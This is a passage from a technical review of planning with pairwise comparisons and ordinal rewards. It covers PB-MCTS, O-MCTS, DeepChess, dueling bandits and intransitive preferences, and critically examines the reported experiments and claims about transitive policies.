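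An earlier version had learned from scores that an expert gave to individual moves. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the comparison network matched the expert's choice 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the earlier version. It also used about 300 adjustable weights instead of 8,000. The complete program won 64 percent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, up from 59 percent. Against Tesauro it won about 42 percent, up from an estimated 35 percent. Learning from comparisons may not account for all of the improvement, because Tesauro notes that the old scores were noisy, and the description of the board had also changed.

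Backgammon uses dice, but this program chose each move after the roll and did not look ahead to later rolls. It only had to pick the best position it could reach, and an ordering of those positions is enough for that.

### DeepChess

*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) puts a comparison network inside a full alpha-beta search. An ordinary alpha-beta program stores two numbers. Alpha is the value of the best option so far for the side to move, and beta is the limit above which the opponent would have avoided the position. DeepChess stores two positions instead, and the network compares each new position with both. If the new position is better than the alpha position, it becomes the new alpha position. If it is better than the beta position, the program abandons that part of the tree. The network always compares positions from White's point of view, so the program reverses the result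 when Black is to move.

The training data came from 640,000 computer chess games. David and colleagues discarded the draws and took ten positions from each of the other games. In each training pair, one position came from a game White had won and the other from a game White had lost, and the network had to tell which was which. It was right 98.0 percent of the time on positions held back from training, and a smaller, faster copy was right 97.1 percent of the time.

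These figures probably overstate how well the network compares positions during a search. David and colleagues describe holding back individual positions, not whole games, so the network had probably trained on other positions from most of the same games. The two positions in a pair also came from different games, while a search mostly compares positions that are a few moves apart.

The matches are better evidence. David and colleagues used the network in place of the evaluation function of Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, and played 100 games in each match.

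| Opponent | Time per game for DeepChess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 30 minutes | 59–41 |
| Falcon | 30 minutes | 51.5–48.5 |
| Falcon | 2 hours | 63.5–36.5 |

The opponents always had 30 minutes. With the same time, DeepChess was about as strong as the original Falcon, even though its network took four times as long to evaluate a position. With two hours, it was clearly stronger. A comparator can evidently replace a hand-tuned evaluation function without loss of strength. David and colleagues did not train a scoring network on the same games, so their results do not show that learning to compare works better than learning to score.

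DeepChess also lacks the guarantee of transitive comparisons in Tesauro's network, because its upper layers combine the features extracted separately from each position. Alpha-beta search needs transitivity. It rejects a move for White once it finds a strong enough reply, on the assumption that any reply Black prefers to that one would also leave White worse off than the best option so far. If comparisons are circular, this can be false, and the search may discard a good move. David and colleagues do not report how often the network's comparisons were circular.

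### A duel at every state, but only one path

A search that must handle chance can also avoid the doubling if the judge compares actions instead of their eventual outcomes. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026; revised from a 2025 paper) studies a model of this kind. In each state, the learner picks a pair of actions, finds out which one won, and moves to a single next state that may depend on the pair. For example, a website might show a user two items and record which one the user clicks, and the pair shown may influence what the user wants next. An episode of H steps follows one path and contains H comparisons, so the number of states doesn't double at each step.

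The loss for choosing a pair is one minus the average of the two actions' Borda scores in that state. Borda scores always exist, so the model allows circular preferences, and preferences may also change from one episode to the next. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy. With S states, K actions and T episodes, and known transition probabilities, Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of the order

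min{HT, (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)},

up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm achieves this. In each state it has a small probability of comparing two random actions, which gives it unbiased estimates of all the Borda scores there.

If the pair did not affect the next state, every state would be a separate dueling bandit, and H³ in the formula would become H². The effect on later states therefore multiplies regret by the cube root of H, or about 2.2 for ten steps. In the case that proves the lower bound, every informative comparison leads to worse states for the rest of the episode, so a single comparison adds regret at each remaining step.

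This is a much milder dependence on depth than doubling, but the number of states matters a great deal. Dividing the bound by HT gives an average regret per step of about (SK/T)^(1/3). With 100 states and ten actions, reducing this to 0.1 takes on the order of a million episodes, and halving it again takes eight times as many. The bound is uninformative until there are more episodes than state-action pairs, and a tree search usually has far more states than it could ever visit.

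The judge's task also differs from that in PB-MCTS, where the judge compares end states. In this model the judge compares two actions in the current state, and the learner's loss depends only on those immediate judgments, added up over the episode. That suits a website meant to give good recommendations at every step. But in the platform game, a judge would have to know whether *jump* is better than *stand still* before seeing where either leads, which is what the planner was supposed to find out.

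## What changes when the planner stores ordered outcomes?

If every outcome has a grade on an ordered scale, the planner can compare each new outcome with stored grades instead of playing a second rollout. Joppen and Fürnkranz proposed this method, ordinal Monte Carlo tree search (O-MCTS), in 2019 and revised it in 2021. In most other respects, it works like ordinary MCTS.

### How O-MCTS works

For every action at every node, O-MCTS counts how often the action has led to each grade. An iteration follows a single path down the tree, plays one rollout, and adds the grade of the final state to the counts of every action on the path. From these counts the node estimates each action's chance of beating each of the others, and averages those chances into a Borda score B(a). It then picks the action with the highest value of

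B(a) + 2C · √(2 ln n / n(a))

This is the UCT formula with the Borda score in place of the average reward. An action without outcomes has no score, so the planner first tries every action once at each node.

Suppose a node in the platform game has these counts:

| | Lost | Still playing | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *jump* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *stand still* | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Four outcomes of *jump* and three of *stand still* make 12 pairs. The lost jump ties with one outcome of *stand still* and loses to the other two, for half a win. The jump that ended in *still playing* beats one outcome and ties with two, for two wins. The two successful jumps each beat all three outcomes, for six wins. *Jump* therefore has 8.5 wins out of 12, a score of 0.71, and *stand still* scores 0.29. With a third action, each score would be the average of two such numbers. If the next rollout goes through *stand still* and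 ends in *still playing*, the planner compares that outcome with all four stored outcomes of *jump*, and the score of *jump* falls to 11/16, or 0.69.

Storing ordered outcomes removes both problems that Joppen and Fürnkranz raised with PB-MCTS. With ten actions, one rollout per action gives a result for all 45 pairs. An iteration on a path of ten nodes takes one rollout instead of up to 512.

Using each outcome in many comparisons could make the planner overconfident, which is why Joppen and colleagues had allowed only one comparison per visit in PB-MCTS. O-MCTS mostly avoids this because its exploration bonus depends on the number of rollouts, not the number of comparisons. However, the bonus does not account for the fact that B(a) also depends on the outcomes of a's rivals, and a rival may have only one or two. For a single decision with fixed odds, Joppen and Fürnkranz prove that regret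 after n rounds is at most of the order of Σ ln n / Δ(a), where Δ(a) is the gap between the best Borda score and a's, and the sum runs over all actions except the best. As with RUCB, the proof does not cover a search tree, where the odds are not fixed.

O-MCTS also needs no return policy. Each node receives one grade and passes it up unchanged, so O-MCTS doesn't inflate results by selecting the better of two. Like MCTS, it can instead underestimate them, because poor early outcomes stay in the counts at full weight.

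Updating the Borda scores took 3 to 20 times as long as updating a running average, depending on the number of grades and actions. Total running time differs much less, because simulating moves usually takes most of it.

### The ordered scale

O-MCTS assumes that the planner can place every state on one ordered scale. If the planner had only a judge that compares two states at a time, it would need new comparisons for each new outcome, and 1,000 rollouts produce 499,500 pairs of outcomes.

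If the judge is transitive, the planner can keep all outcomes in one sorted list and insert each new one by repeated halving, as when ranking actions. A thousand outcomes take at most 8,977 comparisons, or about nine per rollout. Every node can use positions in the list as grades, so the planner in effect builds the ordinal scale during the search. But a single wrong verdict can put an outcome in the wrong half of the list, and the procedure never rechecks that outcome's position.

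Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a planner of this kind for mathematics problems in *LLaMA-Berry*. Each state is a complete solution, and in each action a language model criticises a solution and then rewrites it. A second language model judges pairs of solutions. The planner keeps a table of verdicts on all the solutions found so far, which covers 120 pairs for 16 solutions. It fills in the verdicts that follow by transitivity, ranks the n solutions by their wins, and gives each a score of 1 − (rank − 1)/(n − 1), so the best solution gets 1 and the worst 0. The planner then combines this score with comparisons between a solution and its own rewrites, and uses the result in the ordinary UCT formula.

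Filling in the table by transitivity is risky when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it gets every pair right except that it puts the worst of 16 solutions above the best. The comparisons now form a circle, and every solution beats every other through some chain of them, so all 16 have the same number of wins and the ranking is lost. Zhang and colleagues break such ties with the judge's direct comparisons, but here those are the same comparisons that formed the circle.

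With 16 rollouts, the planner solved 8 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while a version in which the base model scored its own solutions solved 2. On easier school problems, the planner solved 96.1 percent and the other version 81.4 percent. The pairwise judge was also a separate model trained on mathematical solutions, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from comparing.

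A planner can make fewer comparisons by comparing each new outcome with only a few stored ones. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a search for chains of facts that explain how a drug acts on a disease. A language model assesses each new chain alongside a small set of competing chains of similar length. The model still returns a number between −1 and 1, so the comparison improves the scoring, but the search itself uses numbers.

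### Winning often or winning big

Joppen and Fürnkranz illustrate the difference between the two rules with three outcomes for each of two actions. Action a has led to 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. MCTS ranks a higher because its average is 0.4, against 0.3 for b. O-MCTS ranks b higher because a wins only three of the nine comparisons between their outcomes. MCTS's ranking is right if the 1 stands for something ten times as good as 0.1, but if the numbers only record an order, the average has no meaning and O-MCTS's ranking is better justified.

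Ranking by chance of winning can cure the cowardly behaviour of MCTS, since a jump that succeeds seven times in ten beats standing still.

But Borda scores depend on which other moves are available, so this fix can fail. Suppose we add a useless move, such as a step backward, that always leaves the character alive but slightly worse off than standing still. *Jump* beats it 70 percent of the time and *stand still* beats it every time. The Borda scores are then 0.70 for *jump* and (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 for *stand still*. With two such moves, *jump* still has 0.70, but *stand still* rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77, so the planner stands still again.

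Fitting a hidden score to the comparisons would not remove this effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that regularised maximum likelihood, a common way of fitting such scores, ranks options in the same order as their average win rates. A planner could avoid the problem by ranking actions by the number of rivals they beat, which it can also compute from the stored grades. Joppen and Fürnkranz did not test this ranking, but it would put *Jump* first in both examples because *Jump* beats every rival.

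### Putting deaths first

The rule that makes the character jump also makes the planner accept a treatment that kills 49 percent of patients and cures the rest. Joppen and Fürnkranz address this with OH-UCB, a hierarchical variant of O-UCB, the selection rule that O-MCTS uses at each node. OH-UCB applies to a single decision and lets the designer specify that some differences matter more than others.

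The designer lists several levels, each of which uses a coarse or fine version of the scale. For treatments, the top level might distinguish only *dead* from *not dead*, while the next uses the full scale. The algorithm chooses an action as follows.

1. It begins at the top level with all actions.
2. It finds the best remaining action by O-UCB on that level's scale, and drops every action that is significantly worse.
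3. If only one action is left, it plays that action. Otherwise it repeats step 2 with the remaining actions on the next level. After the last level, it plays the best action found there.

"Significantly worse" means that a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one sample tends to have higher values than another, gives a result above a chosen threshold. If the better action has n₁ outcomes, the other has n₂, and the better one wins a share B of the comparisons, the test statistic is

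z = (B − ½) · √(12 n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂ + 1))

Joppen and Fürnkranz drop an action when z exceeds 0.65. (The inequality is reversed in their paper, which must be a mistake.) They apply the test only when each action has more than three outcomes and the two have more than 20 in total.

This threshold is lenient, since the usual one for a 5 percent error rate is about 1.64. If one treatment kills 20 percent of patients and another kills nobody, the harmless one wins 60 percent of the comparisons on the *dead* or *not dead* scale, counting ties as half. With 11 patients each, z is already 0.79 if the deaths match the true rate, so the planner drops the deadly treatment almost as soon as the test applies. With a threshold of 1.64, dropping it would take about 46 patients each.

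The variant still trades deaths against cures, through the threshold and the number of trials, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid doing so. A treatment that kills one patient in a hundred would need about 2,800 trials, and the harmless treatment as many, before its z reached 0.65. Until then, it would usually pass the top level and could win at the next. With enough trials, a treatment that kills one patient in a million and cures the rest loses to a harmless one that cures nobody.

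### Four treatments

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the bandit algorithms on four treatments. Death counts as 0 and perfect wellbeing as 1.

- One treatment kills 20 percent of patients and gives the rest perfect wellbeing.
- Another kills 80 percent and gives the rest perfect wellbeing.
- No treatment gives 0.6.
- A mild treatment gives 0.7.

Each algorithm treated 500 patients, one after another, and the results are averages over 20 runs. MultiSBM is the dueling-bandit baseline, and UCB is the numerical rule that UCT uses. The table shows results for an exploration constant of c = 0.4, which gave UCB and O-UCB their highest average wellbeing among the 11 values tested.

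| Algorithm | Average wellbeing | Deaths among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.780 | 80.5 |
| O-UCB | 0.784 | 84.5 |
| MultiSBM | 0.709 | 67.4 |
| OH-UCB | 0.699 | 4.6 |

OH-UCB settled on the mild treatment. Its average wellbeing was about 0.08 lower than UCB's, with about 76 fewer deaths. Deaths rose with more exploration, up to 33.3 at c = 2, because the algorithm kept returning to the dangerous treatments.

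The treatment that kills 20 percent has both the highest average (0.8) and the highest Borda score (also 0.8, with the mild treatment second at 0.67), so it was the best action for both UCB and O-UCB. Their nearly equal results are therefore no evidence that averages and win chances lead to similar decisions in general. If the mild treatment had given 0.85 instead of 0.7, it would have been the best action for UCB, but the Borda scores would not have changed.

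The hierarchical variant remains untested in a search tree. The planner in the video-game experiment uses plain O-UCB.

### Seven video games

For that experiment, Joppen and Fürnkranz used GVGAI, a collection of simple video games with a common interface. They played the games themselves and picked seven that they thought the planners could solve. In *Zelda*, for example, the player has to find a key and reach a door, and can kill monsters for extra points. In *Whackamole*, the player collects mushrooms and must avoid a cat for 2,000 turns. In *Boulderchase*, it has to dig up ten diamonds while monsters chase it.

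The experiments compared O-MCTS with MCTS, PB-MCTS, MIXMAX and YOLOBOT, a specialised agent that had won several GVGAI competitions. MIXMAX weighted the highest reward seen by one quarter and the average reward by three quarters.

The budgets were 250, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 forward-model calls per move, which makes 28 combinations of game and budget. For each combination, every algorithm except YOLOBOT ran 40 times with each of 36 configurations (four rollout lengths times nine exploration constants). Including YOLOBOT's 1,120 games, the total was 162,400 games.

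A lost game always counted as worse than one still in progress, and a won game as better. Within each of these three groups, a higher score was better. The ordinal planners needed only this order. For MCTS, Joppen and Fürnkranz converted the order into numbers by giving each group a third of the range from 0 to 1 and spreading the scores evenly within that third.

For each combination, they took the best configuration of each algorithm and ranked the five algorithms by win rate, breaking ties by average score. The last column gives the plain average of the 28 win rates they report.

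| Algorithm | Average rank | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| O-MCTS | 1.6 | 82% |
| MCTS | 2.5 | 81% |
| YOLOBOT | 2.6 | 72% |
| PB-MCTS | 3.5 | 67% |
| MIXMAX | 4.7 | 57% |

Joppen and Fürnkranz ran a Friedman test, which checks whether the ranks differ at all, and then compared pairs of algorithms with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. O-MCTS was significantly better than MCTS and PB-MCTS at the 99 percent level. They don't claim that it was significantly better than YOLOBOT, which was built for a time limit of 20 milliseconds and may not make good use of more time.

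The win rates varied a lot between games:

| Game and budget | O-MCTS | MCTS | YOLOBOT | PB-MCTS | MIXMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaws*, 250 | 85% | 85% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| *Chase*, 250 | 40% | 32.5% | 90% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| *Zelda*, 500 | 62.5% | 75% | 77.5% | 50% | 35% |
| *Boulderchase*, 1,000 | 50% | 32.5% | 52.5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| *Boulderchase*, 10,000 | 62.5% | 75% | 45% | 82.5% | 30% |

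PB-MCTS came first only in *Boulderchase* with 10,000 calls, where it beat O-MCTS by 20 percentage points. But with 40 games per configuration, a win rate near 70 percent has a standard error of about 7 points.

When Joppen and Fürnkranz counted only won games, PB-MCTS scored significantly better than MCTS. In *Whackamole* with 10,000 calls, it averaged 60.1 points against 44.4 for MCTS, even with its few losses included. Counting only wins favours a risky player, because it leaves out the games lost by taking risks. MIXMAX shows the same pattern more strongly. It went straight for points, for example by approaching monsters that MCTS fled from, and often died.

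### More points, hardly more wins

O-MCTS ranked above MCTS in 22 of the 28 combinations. In 15 of those 22, the two had the same win rate, often 100 percent, and O-MCTS ranked higher only because its average score was higher. In the 13 combinations where the win rates differed, O-MCTS won more often in seven and MCTS in six. The experiment is therefore good evidence that O-MCTS collects more points in these games, but weak evidence that it wins more of them. This fits videos of the games, in which O-MCTS often took actions that raised the score, while MCTS played more safely, sometimes too safely.

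MCTS may have failed to pursue points because their rewards were too small to affect its search, rather than because averaging made it play cautiously. If the scores in a game range over 1,000 points, the conversion makes one point worth 1/3,000 of a reward, which is tiny next to UCT's exploration bonus. O-MCTS counts the same point as a full win.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Joppen and Fürnkranz partly tested this by adding a version of MCTS that rescales the rewards at each node, so that the lowest one seen there becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In that comparison of six algorithms, it had an average rank of 3.1, the same as ordinary MCTS, while O-MCTS did better at 1.9. Simple rescaling is evidently not enough, but the size of the numbers may still matter, because a single death at a node sets the lowest reward there and leaves all the surviving outcomes close together again.

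The results also can't show which conversion into numbers would have suited MCTS best, because Joppen and Fürnkranz tried only one. They concede that MCTS could probably do better with another. They count it as an advantage of O-MCTS that it doesn't need a conversion, and this is an advantage for a designer who doesn't have good numbers.

Choosing the best of 36 configurations for each combination overstates all the win rates, but probably does not explain O-MCTS's lead. Joppen and Fürnkranz also ranked every configuration across all games and budgets. With five-move rollouts, O-MCTS ranked above every MCTS configuration when it used any of the tested exploration constants except zero. The best PB-MCTS configuration came 62nd, behind several MCTS configurations.

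The gap between O-MCTS and PB-MCTS is harder to interpret because the two differ in the number of rollouts per iteration, the kind of winner they look for and the outcomes they pass up the tree. A version of PB-MCTS with one rollout per iteration would show how much of the gap comes from the second rollout.

A budget measured in forward-model calls also doesn't count the time spent computing Borda scores, so a planner that spends 20 times as long on its updates gets just as many calls. All the grades came from numerical scores, so the experiment includes no problem where such scores were unavailable.

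### Noisy rewards and ordinal learning

The computation O-MCTS needs grows in proportion to the number of different grades. With three grades this hardly matters, but if random noise makes every outcome slightly different, each rollout adds a new grade. Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, group neighbouring grades into buckets to limit this. In their main method, the permitted number of buckets grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. When the limit allows another bucket, the method splits the fullest one at the median of the last three values that fell into it. The scale for an action therefore becomes finer as the search explores that action more.

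The tests used *Zelda*, *Whackamole* and *Jaws*, with a real time limit per move and 100 runs per setting. Bucketing made no significant difference to wins, scores or the number of iterations. The planner rarely completed more than 4,000 iterations per move, apparently too few for the time saved by bucketing to show. At this scale, the extra computation in O-MCTS does not seem to be a serious problem.

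The noise had a much larger effect. With a standard deviation of 10 points, MCTS almost stopped winning, while O-MCTS kept most of its wins, including between 60 and 90 percent in *Jaws*. One likely reason is that UCT's exploration bonus suits rewards between 0 and 1. If the noise is much larger, a lucky first result can outweigh the bonus for a long time. The win chances that O-MCTS uses stay between 0 and 1 however large the noise is. Noise did hurt O-MCTS in *Zelda*, where picking up the key earns only one point but is necessary to win. In *Whackamole*, O-MCTS won more often with noise, perhaps because the noise hid the points for mushrooms next to the cat.

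Stored grades also work without a search tree. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) uses them in Q-learning, a method that learns from experience how good each action is in each state. Ordinary Q-learning stores an estimated total reward for each action. The ordinal version stores a distribution of grades and picks actions by their average chance of beating the others. For problems with too many states to list, neural networks predict the distributions.

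On two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm, the ordinal versions mostly did about as well as the numerical ones after enough training. The main difference appeared when the rewards were rescaled by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100, which preserves their order. On the arm problem, the numerical network succeeded in nearly all attempts with the original rewards but only about 60 percent with the rescaled ones. The ordinal network, which rescaling cannot affect, succeeded in nearly all of them. The numerical network's drop shows that its learning method was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, not that averaging is the wrong goal. The ordinal version took up to about twice as much computing time.

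## Does the planner reach a transitive policy when preferences are circular?

A judge who compares states in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen when states are graded on a single scale. Joppen and Fürnkranz write that PB-MCTS arrives at a transitive policy anyway. This is true only in the weak sense that the planner ends up with one move for each decision. When preferences are circular, that move depends on how the tree groups the options.

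### Circles from features and votes

The robot judge prefers whichever state is better on two of three features. Colaço Carr and colleagues trace this rule to May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). May argued against utility theory, claiming that in many economic situations no assignment of numbers to options fits people's preferences even approximately.

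Condorcet's paradox has the same structure, with voters in place of features. Suppose three voters rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two-to-one majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The "voters" can also be one person on different days. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor who meets a student three times a week, teaches in a different building each day, and always picks the meeting place closer to where she has just taught. On any one day she ranks the three places, A, B and C, by distance, so her preferences are transitive. Over many weeks, though, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

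A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle. If preferences change but are transitive at every moment, the three win rates can therefore add up to at most 2, an average of two thirds. Regenwetter and colleagues applied limits of this kind to many sets of data on human and animal choices and found no more violations than chance would produce. They concluded that most reported circles are compatible with changing but transitive preferences.

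### Circles from chance

Random outcomes can make preferences between actions circular even if the judge is consistent, as in the earlier example with grades from 1 to 5. For a more even circle, suppose there are nine end states, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three actions leads to one of three states with equal probability.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Beats | Pairs of outcomes it wins, out of nine |
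|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 |

Each action beats the next with probability 5/9, even though the states are strictly ordered. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2017), in *A Treatise on Sucker's Bets*, count the same wins for three decks of cards. The title refers to a gambler who lets the opponent choose a deck first and can then always choose one that is more likely to win.

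*Intransitive Dice* (2013) credits Steinhaus and Trybuła with first noticing, in 1959, that independent random quantities can beat each other in a circle. The numbers in the table come from the Lo Shu, an ancient Chinese magic square. According to Poddiakov's *Self-Similar Structures of Nontransitive Dice Sets* (2023), Leo Moser discovered that the square's rows beat each other in a circle, and Martin Gardner published the discovery in 1963.

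The rows of a magic square have equal sums, so all three actions have an average rank of 5. A planner that averaged numerical rewards would never have circular preferences, but the action with the highest average would depend on the numbers the designer chose, even if they never reversed the order of any two states. For example, if only the top state is worth 1 and the others 0, A has the highest average. If every state ranked 6 or higher is worth 1, B does, and if every state ranked 3 or higher is worth 1, C does.

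Such circles are rare among actions picked at random. There are 1,680 ways to deal nine numbered cards into three decks of three, and Ekhad and Zeilberger counted 30 (1.8 percent) that form a circle in either direction. With twelve cards per deck, the share is about 0.4 percent. But circles are common among evenly matched actions. *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) cites a proof that three random dice whose faces have equal sums form a circle with a probability that approaches 1/4 as the number of faces grows. If the sums can differ, the die with the higher sum nearly always beats the other, which puts the dice in a consistent order.

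One duel per pair of actions provides almost no evidence about whether a node contains a real circle. In *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2011) proved that when a decision maker compares each pair of three options by drawing one sample of each, the three verdicts form a circle with probability at most 8/27, or about 30 percent. The probability is 26 percent for the actions in the table and almost the same, 25 percent, for three identical actions with no ties.

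With many duels, the win rates can help identify the cause. If the judge is transitive, any three outcomes, one from each action, have a consistent ranking. The true win rates around a circle of three actions can then add up to at most 2, even when outcomes are random, which is the same limit as for the professor's choices. If the sum is higher, the judge must be circular too.

People also choose in circles among gambles of this kind. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2016) reports that, in an experiment with lotteries designed to produce such circles, circular choices could be the most common pattern, even after the researchers had considered explanations based on random but transitive preferences. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake, and Fishburn's (1991) survey notes that some see circular preferences as reasoned comparisons. A planner may break the circle wherever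 is convenient if the preferences are mistakes, but if they are reasoned, the choice of where to break it needs a justification.

### The claim and its evidence

Joppen and Fürnkranz claim that, even in a non-transitive domain, "PB-MCTS will nevertheless obtain a transitive policy", because the structure of the tree cannot reflect circular preferences among actions A, B and C. They illustrate this with a small figure and call the effect a bias in its caption. They repeat the sentence and the figure in 2021.

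They offer no proof, and their experiments don't test the claim. In the video games, as in the earlier 8-puzzle experiment, the program derived every preference from numerical scores, so the judge's preferences were never circular. Chance could still have produced circular preferences among the actions, but neither paper reports whether it did.

It is also unclear what a "transitive policy" is, since transitivity is a property of preferences and a policy only gives a move for each state. The claim could mean only that the planner chooses one move in each state and doesn't cycle between states. It could also mean, more strongly, that the planner's choices all follow from one ranking of the possible outcomes, so that it would choose the same outcome however the decisions were arranged in the tree.

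### Three trees with the same end states

To test the strong reading, suppose A, B and C are end states, and the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent first chooses whether to take C or go on. If it goes on, it chooses between A and B.

PB-MCTS compares A with B at the lower node and returns A, the winner. At the root it then compares A with C, and C wins. (The first rollout after *go on* may end in B, because its moves are random, but this affects only one comparison.) The two other ways of arranging the same end states give different results:

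| Lower node | Outcome it returns | Comparison at the root | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A with C | C |
| B or C | B | B with A | A |
| A or C | C | C with B | B |

In each case the planner chooses the option that was not in the lower comparison. This always happens when three options form a circle, because each option beats only one of the others. The winner of the lower comparison has already beaten that option, so it loses to the remaining one.

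The claim is correct on the weak reading, because in each tree the planner has one move for every decision and would not change it on reaching the lower node. In the first tree, it rejects *go on* because it correctly predicts that it would then take A, which is worse than C. But the strong reading fails, because the same three end states and the same preferences lead to three different choices, depending on the tree. The planner also takes C in the first tree although it could have reached B, which the judge prefers to C.

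### The same effect in voting

A committee that votes on options in pairs has the same problem. With the three voters above, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three options win. If the committee votes on A against B first, A wins but then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, A wins overall, and if it starts with A against C, B does.

This assumes that voters support their favourite in each pair. Voters who look ahead would know that A will lose to C in the second vote, so a first vote for A is effectively a vote for C. Two of the three prefer B to C, so B wins the first vote and then beats C.

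PB-MCTS also reaches B if the agent's actual decisions follow this order, first discarding A or B and later choosing between the remaining option and C. The lower node returns C if the agent discards B, and B if it discards A. The root then compares C with B and chooses B. In the first tree of the table, the planner also compared A with B before bringing in C, but it chose C because the agent could take C only at the first decision. The result therefore depends on the order of the agent's decisions as well as the order of the comparisons.

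### When the circle comes from chance

With random outcomes, the arrangement of the tree still determines the result, but in a different way. Let A, B and C now be the three actions from the table of ranks, and suppose the agent can either take C at once or choose between A and B at a lower node. As long as the lower node is comparing A with B, the best preference policy returns the better of their two outcomes, and C beats that outcome in only 7/27 of the duels at the root (26 percent). C would win 5/9 of them (56 percent) if the lower node always returned an outcome of A. In each of the other two arrangements, the action that can be taken at once wins 10/27 of the duels (37 percent).

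PB-MCTS therefore tends to go on to the lower node rather than choose C. With α = 0.51, and if the observed win rates match these figures, the root rules out C after about 30 duels, while the lower node needs almost 1,200 visits to rule out B. After that, the lower node mostly returns outcomes of A, which lose to C more often than they win. But by then the root rarely tries C, so C's record there changes very slowly.

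O-MCTS chooses differently in the same tree because it passes every outcome up without selecting the better of two. If a share q of the outcomes from the lower node come from A and the rest from B, C beats a random one of them with probability 4/9 + q/9, which is more than 1/2 when q is more than 1/2. Since A beats B, O-MCTS chooses A more often at the lower node in the long run, and therefore chooses C at the root.

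| Decisions | PB-MCTS, fixed circle | PB-MCTS, chance circle | O-MCTS, chance circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or go on, then A or B | C | A | C |
| A or go on, then B or C | A | B | A |
| B or go on, then A or C | B | C | B |

The last column assumes enough visits to detect small differences. The column before it assumes that the lower node identifies the better of its two actions while the root has few new duels. Neither algorithm chooses the same action in all three trees. The fixed circle has no column for O-MCTS because O-MCTS needs every outcome on one scale.

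### All three actions at one node

If a single decision offers A, B and C, the tree no longer imposes an order on the comparisons, so the bandit algorithm has to choose among actions whose pairwise preferences form a circle. RUCB keeps an action as a candidate only if it could still beat every other action. In a circle, each action loses to one of the others, so no candidates remain once the estimates are precise enough.

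How soon this happens depends on the margins. If α = 0.51, every pair has the same number of duels and the observed win rates match the true ones, it takes six duels per pair when the verdicts never vary. In the 5/9 example it takes almost 1,400 per pair, or more than 4,000 visits to the node.

Joppen and colleagues specify how PB-MCTS picks a champion when there are candidates, but not what it should do when there are none. A program could use the rule of Zoghi and colleagues, which picks the champion at random from all the actions. The hardest competitor is then the action that beats the champion, so RUCB compares A with C, B with A, and C with B, in random order. Zoghi and colleagues' proofs assume a Condorcet winner, so the proofs give no guarantee in this case.

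In the node's duels, an action therefore almost never faces itself. This removes the only limit on the doubling of rollouts below the node, and the bias from returning the better outcome never fades. In the 5/9 example, every action has an average rank of 5, but if each pair duels equally often, the node returns outcomes with an average rank of about 6.6. A preference circle deep in the tree can therefore make the moves that lead to it look better than they are.

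When the search ends, RUCB returns the action that beats the most others. In a circle, each action beats exactly one other, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first action in the list, reordering the list can change the move. With fewer duels, one action often appears to win by chance. After nine duels per pair in the 5/9 example, there is a 70 percent chance that one action is ahead of both the others, and it is equally likely to be any of the three.

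O-MCTS doesn't keep a set of candidate actions, so it can't run out of them. In the 5/9 example, each action beats one rival with probability 5/9 and the other with probability 4/9, so every Borda score is one half. The exploration bonus then spreads the visits almost evenly. Joppen and Fürnkranz don't say how O-MCTS chooses its final move, but chance determines the result whether a program takes the action with the highest estimated score or the one with the most visits.

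A circle with unequal margins can have a single Borda winner, which gives O-MCTS a definite answer. But that answer can change with the other available actions, as it did with the useless moves in the platform game, and even a duplicate action can affect the result. If the 5/9 node has a fourth action identical to B, A's Borda score rises to 0.52, B and its copy stay at 0.50, and C falls to 0.48. O-MCTS then prefers A, although the agent can't reach any new outcome.

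### Why no planner can do better on the strong reading

PB-MCTS can guarantee one choice per node if the program has a rule for ties, but when preferences are circular, no planner can both follow a single ranking and respect the judge's verdict whenever only two options are available. If the planner chooses A from A, B and C, it has to switch to C when B becomes unavailable, because the judge prefers C to A. A planner following a ranking would not change its choice when an option it had rejected was removed. The same argument applies if it first chooses B or C.

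When moves have no random effects, a planner can achieve the more modest goal of making its choice independent of the tree's shape. It would have to compare all the end states the agent can reach together, instead of settling one node at a time. The three trees would then be the same problem and get the same answer. But a large tree has far too many end states for this. Every option would also still lose to another, so the planner would need either an arbitrary rule for breaking ties or a deliberately random choice.

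## What is the best policy under circular preferences?

In a preference circle, every option loses to another, but a random choice among the options can avoid losing to any of them on average. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) calls such a choice a von Neumann winner.

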